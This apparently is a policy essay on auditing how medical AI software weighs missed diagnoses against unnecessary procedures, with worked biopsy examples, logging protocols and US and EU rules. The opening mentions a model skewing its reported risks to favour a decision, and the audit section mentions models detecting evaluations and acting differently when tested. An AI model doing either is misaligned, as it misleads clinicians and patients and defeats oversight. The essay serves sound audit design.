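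A model could also skew the probabilities it reports to favour one decision. If it reported half the true odds, a hospital's ratio of ten would in effect become five, and a patient with a 12% risk would appear to have one of about 6% and stay at home.

There is some evidence that telling a model how heavily to weight each error changes its probability estimates, even though the weights have no bearing on whether a patient is ill. When Yamin and colleagues repeated their plain question about a patient's probability of disease, the answers typically differed by 9 to 11 percentage points. When they added the weights, the estimates typically shifted by 11 points for GPT-5 at high reasoning, 14 at minimal reasoning, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for Llama. These figures do not show the direction of the shifts, so they are not evidence that the models adjusted their estimates to favour a particular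 decision. A developer can reduce the problem by leaving the weights out of the prompt that asks for the probability, though the model may still infer what the number is for.

A hospital can detect consistent shading in a model's risk estimates by comparing them with patients' outcomes. If 12% of the patients given a 6% risk turn out to be emergencies, the hospital will notice once it has enough cases. But checking calibration can't show whether the model left out information. A model that gave every patient the average risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help the hospital choose between patients.

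Separating the two steps means the decision rule can't use the diagnostic information that Yamin and colleagues found in models' decisions but not in their stated probabilities. They also warn that fine-tuning might systematically distort the stated probabilities. Smolin and Wilder, however, inferred a single degree of belief for each case from a model's answers to differently worded questions, and found that stated probabilities were relatively good measures of it, especially for the most capable models. A hospital can measure how much the rule loses by omitting this information if it uses its declared weights to score its own software's decisions and the rule's decisions on the same reviewed cases.

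## What an audit could check and what the rules require

Someone has to check the finished system against the weighting the hospital has declared, whether the hospital steers its model with a prompt, retrains it or leaves the weighing to separate code. Researchers have developed most of the methods an auditor would need. The harder tasks are choosing informative test cases and making sure the results still hold when real patients use the system.

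### An audit step by step

The auditor first lists the options the system can recommend and the outcomes that matter. For software that advises on prostate biopsies, the options might be biopsy and monitoring, and the outcomes might be a missed high-grade cancer and an unnecessary biopsy.

Next, the auditor obtains the declared weights in writing, along with the software version, prompt template and patients they apply to. Suppose the hospital declares that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, which implies a threshold of 10%. The auditor and the hospital should also agree on how far the software may depart from that ratio before they see the results, because otherwise they could widen the range until the software passed. They might accept ratios from 7 to 12, which imply thresholds from 12.5% down to 7.7%.

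The auditor then builds cases that would expose a different weighting. A plausible rival is a ratio of four, with a threshold of 20%:

| Risk of high-grade cancer | Advice at a ratio of nine | Advice at a ratio of four |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | Monitor | Monitor |
| 10% to 20% | Biopsy | Monitor |
| Above 20% | Biopsy | Biopsy |

Software with a ratio of four departs from the declared policy only for men whose risk is between 10% and 20%. Suppose the auditor takes 1,000 men from the clinic's records, and 120 of them are in that band. The software would give the other 880 the advice the hospital promised, so the auditor could truthfully report 88% agreement with the declared policy, even though the software gives a missed cancer less than half its declared weight.

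The range of risks where test cases can distinguish the two ratios depends on the software's options. Suppose the software can also order a scan before deciding, and a scan counts as 0.45 of an unnecessary biopsy. With a ratio of nine, it should order scans for men with risks from 5% to 55%. With a ratio of four, it should start at about 11%. The useful cases are now those with risks between 5% and 11%, and the cases built for the two-option version would reveal almost nothing about which ratio the software uses.

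For each case, the auditor asks for the software's risk estimate and its recommendation in separate sessions, several times each. The auditor also needs a reference risk from another source, such as the share of similar past patients who had the disease. Yamin and colleagues used groups of at least 300 patients for two of their diagnostic tasks, but 300 would be too few here. If 15% of 300 men had cancer, the 95% margin of error would be about 4 percentage points either way, which covers most of the band between 10% and 20%. With 3,000 men, it would be about 1.3 points.

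The auditor can now estimate the revealed weights. These invented results come from 100 men, 20 at each level of risk:

| Reference risk | 11% | 13% | 15% | 17% | 19% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsies recommended, out of 20 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 18 |

A logistic curve fitted to these results reaches one half at 15%, so the estimated ratio is 5.7. The 95% interval is 14.1% to 15.9% for the threshold and 5.3 to 6.1 for the ratio. The software has failed because the whole interval lies outside the agreed range.

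Yamin and colleagues calculated their intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the cases at random many times and refitting the weights each time. An auditor who does this has to redraw by patient, keeping all of a patient's cases together. If the 20 cases at each level were rewordings of one man's record, treating them as the records of 20 different men would make the interval far too narrow.

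Finally, the auditor compares the declared and revealed weights, using the software's own risk estimates to find out what went wrong. The table gives four possible results for software with a declared ratio of nine:

| Reference risk where advice changes | Software's own estimate for those men | Ratio it applies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | Follows the declared weighting |
| 15% | 10% | 9 | Applies the right weighting but underestimates risk |
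| 15% | 15% | 5.7 | Estimates risk correctly but applies the wrong weighting |
| 10% | 5% | 19 | Two errors cancel out |

In the last row, men receive the advice the hospital intended because the errors in the software's risk estimates and weighting cancel out. An auditor who looked only at recommendations would pass the software, even though it would tell a man with a 10% risk that his risk was 5%. If the developer corrected the estimates without changing the weighting, the errors would no longer cancel out. All these findings assume that the software bases its recommendations on the risk estimate it states, which the evidence on current models only partly supports.

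The auditor should repeat the test after every update to the model or its instructions. A full audit may be unnecessary each time, but the auditor needs some new cases, because the developer might have trained the model on the old ones.

### What can defeat an audit

The audit's cases may not represent the patients who use the software. Suppose the software switches to recommending biopsy at a risk of 6% for men under 65 and at 16% for older men. An audit that pooled equal numbers from each group could put the threshold at about 11%, a ratio of about eight, and pass the software because that matches the declared weighting. But the ratio is nearly 16 for the younger men and about five for the older men, so neither group gets the declared weighting. The auditor needs enough cases near the threshold in each group that matters.

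An audit that uses tidy case summaries and multiple-choice answers may not show how a chatbot responds to a worried patient's rambling message, because the answer format alone can change a model's advice.

A model may also behave differently when a case looks like a test. In 2026, AI companies and government testers reported that leading models often detect evaluations. Those reports mostly concern safety tests, and a model could detect a medical audit without changing its advice. An auditor could check whether the advice changes by submitting some cases through the hospital's ordinary system, mixed with real requests, and comparing the model's threshold in those cases with its threshold in the open test.

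Vendors can replace the model behind a product without telling customers. A hospital could watch for this by running the same 20 borderline cases every night. If the software usually recommends a biopsy in about ten of them, a jump to 18 would be a good reason to repeat the audit, because random variation would produce a count that high only about once in 5,000 nights.

Deployers can also change the weighting. An insurer could pass an audit with one system prompt and rewrite the prompt the next day. An audit certificate therefore needs to specify the exact prompt it covers, and somebody has to record which prompt was in use for each piece of advice.

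### Logging what the system did

*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes MedLog, a protocol that creates a record each time a person or another program uses a medical AI model. Each record has nine fields: header, model, user, target (usually the patient), inputs, internal artifacts, outputs, outcomes and feedback.

Several of these fields would help an auditor. The model field identifies the version, so it would show a silent update if the vendor changed the version number honestly. The inputs should include the prompts and instructions, so an auditor could see whether the deployer had changed them. The internal artifacts field is optional and can include confidence scores. Outcomes can be added later, for instance when a biopsy result comes back.

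Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four settings in Switzerland, Vietnam and the United States. At an intensive care unit in Bern, it produced 223,840 records on 212 patients in 114 days. The unit used a model that warns of circulatory and respiratory failure, and staff had complained of frequent alarms just after admission. In the log, 16.5% of all alarms came in the first hour after admission. These early alarms were about as common in patients who stayed stable as in those who later deteriorated. The hospital stopped sending doctors any alerts generated in that hour.

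The hospital thereby changed the weighting of its alert system, judging that missing an alert in the first hour mattered less than interrupting doctors already watching the patient closely. An auditor who tested only the model would not notice the change, because the model still produced the alerts.

The log also showed an error that staff had not noticed. The model's risk estimate fell as a patient's last laboratory results aged from under two hours to over 22, even in patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. This suggested that the fault behind the missing alarms lay in the risk estimate. An auditor who saw only the missing alarms might conclude that the hospital had set the cut-off too high.

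MedLog has no separate field for the declared weights or for options the system considered and rejected, so a hospital would have to add them. Outcome data will also be incomplete. Men seldom have a biopsy when the software advises against it, so the hospital may not learn for years whether they had cancer. The researchers suggest sampling records according to risk to limit the data, but an auditor would want the sample to include plenty of borderline cases, which may not look risky.

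An audit could also use simpler records, such as approval rates before and after clinicians review the AI's decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes documents from WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six US states in which AI helps decide whether to authorise treatment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the documents through a lawsuit. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved 22 of every 38, which raised the approval rate to 84%.

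The vendors earn part of their pay from savings on denied care, so their systems may give too little weight to wrongly refusing treatment. The figures do not prove this, because a system that sends every doubtful request to a clinician would produce the same pattern. To tell which explanation is right, an auditor would need the AI's probability for each request and the instructions it received.

### US rules on medical devices

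None of the main US or EU rules requires a developer to state numerically how its software weighs benefits against harms. Several require a related explanation, and a regulator could interpret some of these requirements as covering the weighting.

US medical device law requires FDA to judge safety and effectiveness by "weighing any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". FDA's benefit-risk guidance for devices, finalized in 2012 and updated in 2019, lists the factors its reviewers consider, including the size, probability and duration of benefits, the severity and frequency of harms, the available alternatives and patients' views. For diagnostic devices, the factors include the risk from "false-positive or false-negative results", but the applicant does not have to state how many false positives are as bad as one false negative.

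FDA also weighs the benefits and risks of the product as a whole. Suppose two companies sell the same biopsy software, one with a threshold of 10% and the other with 20%. FDA could reasonably find that the benefits of each outweigh its risks. A hospital that bought an authorised product would know that FDA considered its overall balance acceptable, but not which ratio the software would apply to patients. Most AI devices, however, reach the US market by a different route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

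Much decision-support software is not legally a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted software that meets four conditions, including that it must not analyse medical images and must serve health professionals. It must also let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that they do not rely primarily on the software (Covington, *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, 2026).

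A hospital could argue that this basis includes the weighting. A doctor who sees a 15% risk and a recommendation for biopsy can check the 15% against the patient's record, but needs the threshold to check how the software got from the risk to the recommendation. However, weights and thresholds do not appear in the law, and a developer could argue that describing the evidence and the method is enough.

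On 6 January 2026, FDA issued final guidance that revised its interpretation of the exemption and replaced guidance from 2022. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that FDA did not seek public comment before issuing the guidance and that it does not mention AI. According to Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA’s 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), FDA now expects clear, accessible documentation from companies that want the exemption. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that on 7 January FDA withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software.

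The exemption does not cover software for patients. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's existing policies still apply to device software that patients or caregivers use. Whether a general chatbot counts as a device depends largely on the use its developer intends, so a company can avoid much of this regulation by not presenting its chatbot as a tool for diagnosis or treatment.

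### The US model card

A separate US rule covers electronic health record software that the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies. From January 2025 until 28 December 2026, certified products that come with a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, must give users 31 pieces of information about the tool, a set often called a model card.

The rule in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) covers the tool's funding, purpose, training data, fairness, testing and upkeep. It also requires disclosure of "known risks, inappropriate settings, inappropriate uses, or known limitations". One item is a "description of value that the intervention produces as an output", but "value" means the number or category the tool outputs. A developer could complete all 31 items without disclosing the cut-off for an alert. The performance measures might not reveal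 it either, because a developer could report the area under the curve, which does not depend on the cut-off.

The funding item comes closest to disclosing whose priorities a tool serves. If a hospital learned that an opioid manufacturer had paid for a pain-treatment alert, as happened with Practice Fusion, it would know to examine the alert's recommendations closely. It would still have to test the alert to find out how far its recommendations leaned towards opioids.

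ONC proposed abolishing the model card in December 2025 and published its final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. GAO's report to Congress on the rule, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives 28 December 2026 as the main effective date. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that HTI-5 also ends the duty to manage a predictive tool's risks and to keep information about the tool up to date.

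According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC found that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that FDA and a federal anti-discrimination rule were better suited to address algorithm safety. A large majority of commenters on this part of the proposal opposed it. Some argued that the cards were mainly for the hospital staff who buy and supervise software. The California Attorney General (2026) compared the card to a nutrition label in a letter to ONC.

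The opponents are right that low use at the bedside is a poor measure of the card's value, since a hospital may need to read a card only once, before it buys the product. But abolishing the card does not remove a disclosure of the weighting, because the card never required one. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 items into their contracts. A hospital that does so could add three more: the threshold for each recommendation, the reason for choosing it, and the right to notice before it changes.

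### EU rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires a device's risks to be acceptable "when weighed against the benefits to the patient". The manufacturer's technical documentation must include a benefit-risk analysis. Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment also needs an assessment by an outside organisation called a notified body. The European Commission proposed a broad revision of the regulation in December 2025 to reduce its burden on manufacturers.

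The regulation's rules on clinical evaluation provide a stronger basis for a declared weighting. A manufacturer must plan this evaluation and specify the "parameters to be used to determine" whether the benefit-risk ratio is acceptable. For software that recommends biopsies, a natural parameter would be the number of unnecessary biopsies considered as bad as one missed cancer. But a manufacturer could instead promise to detect 95% of cancers and correctly clear 70% of healthy men. Those targets reflect a judgement about the two errors, but the manufacturer would not have stated how much each one counts.

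The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to requiring developers to document the weighting. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and "the relevance of the different parameters". AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment. The duty was originally due to apply to these devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying it until as late as August 2028. On either timetable, it does not yet apply to most medical AI in December 2026.

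Such a duty would have been useful for the US care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. Its manufacturer would have had to state that the system was designed to predict spending, and a reviewer might then have asked what happens to patients who need care but do not receive it. The designers of the AI Clinician would have had to disclose that they rewarded it only for patients' survival.

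The same words would reveal less about an LLM. A developer could truthfully write that it optimised the model to predict text and then to earn high ratings from people and rubrics. That answer contains no cost ratio, because nobody chose one. A regulator who wanted the ratio would have to read "the relevance of the different parameters" as covering weights that only testing can reveal, but the phrase could just as easily refer to the model's inputs.

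The Act also requires developers to document "any possible trade-off", but only trade-offs in the technical solutions they adopt to comply with it. For example, a developer might have to explain why it gave up some accuracy to make a system more robust. The requirement does not clearly cover the trade-off between missed cancers and unnecessary biopsies.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and their deployers must generally keep the logs for at least six months. These requirements are less detailed than MedLog, and six months is often too short to learn whether a patient had cancer.

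### How this compares with a new drug

A company applying to sell a drug in the United States must explain why the drug's benefits exceed its risks, but it does not have to use numerical weights. The table compares this requirement with the rules for AI.

| Rule | Must the company weigh the product's benefits against its risks? | Must it state the weighting behind advice to patients? | Who can read the explanation? |
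|---|---|---|---|
| US drug application | Yes | Not applicable | FDA, and the public in part after approval |
| US device review for novel products | Yes | No | FDA, with a public summary |
| US exempt decision-support software | No | Only if "basis" includes it | Professionals who use it |
| US model card, until 28 December 2026 | No | No | Selected users of the software |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | Notified body and authorities, with a public summary for some devices |
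| EU AI Act, once it applies | No, but it must manage risks | Partly, through what the system optimises for | Mainly authorities |

Once a drug is on the market, a doctor and a patient decide whether its benefits are worth its harms in their case, and the label helps by listing how often each effect occurred. An AI system may do that weighing itself, thousands of times a day. A duty modelled on drug regulation would therefore require the company to explain both why the product does more good than harm, as companies already do for many devices, and why its recommendations strike the balance they do between benefit and harm.

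For the biopsy software, the second part could fit in a paragraph. The company would state the threshold of 10% and the ratio of nine, say whether they came from urologists or patients, and report how many cancers and unnecessary biopsies to expect at 10%, 15% and 20%. A hospital that disagreed with the 10% threshold could then see what a different one would change.

### Developers' objections

Developers object to the cost of documentation. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) estimated that its proposal would save them more than 1.4 million hours in the first year, or about 4,000 hours each. These savings would come from removing 34 certification criteria and revising seven, so the estimate is little guide to how much time the model card alone takes. The final rule removed only 14 criteria, and Pennic puts its savings at $108.1 million a year. The EHR Association (2026),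 which represents developers of health record software, welcomed many of the changes, but its short statement does not mention model cards.

Stating the cut-off for one alert takes almost no work, because the developer already has the number. Testing an LLM takes more. The 100-case audit described above would require 1,000 queries if the auditor asked for both the risk and the recommendation five times per case. At 15 minutes per case, a doctor would need 25 hours to prepare the cases. That is modest for one decision, but preparing cases for a chatbot that advises on 1,000 decisions would take 25,000 hours. A sensible rule would start with common decisions in which an error could kill or seriously injure someone.

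Trade secrecy is a weaker objection to disclosing a threshold than to disclosing a system prompt or training rubric, which may have commercial value. Any customer can estimate a threshold by running test cases, and learning that a product recommends biopsy at a 10% estimated risk of cancer would not help a competitor copy the model. Developers could show prompts and rubrics to a regulator in confidence, as they do with technical documentation under the AI Act, and publish only the resulting thresholds. Patients would then depend on the regulator to notice if the prompt favoured the company paying for it.

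The best objection to publishing a number is that it would look more precise than it is. If a model's ratio ranges from 4 to 11.5 depending on how a patient words the question, a label of "nine" would mislead most readers. The FDA gave a similar reason for not using formulas to approve drugs.

Publishing a range would meet much of this objection. The label for the software in the example could give its ratio as 5.3 to 6.1 with the hospital's own template, along with the version and test date. A chatbot's label could give the full range across common wordings. A developer would find a range as wide as 4 to 11.5 awkward to publish, but a man with a 15% risk would have good reason to want to know it.
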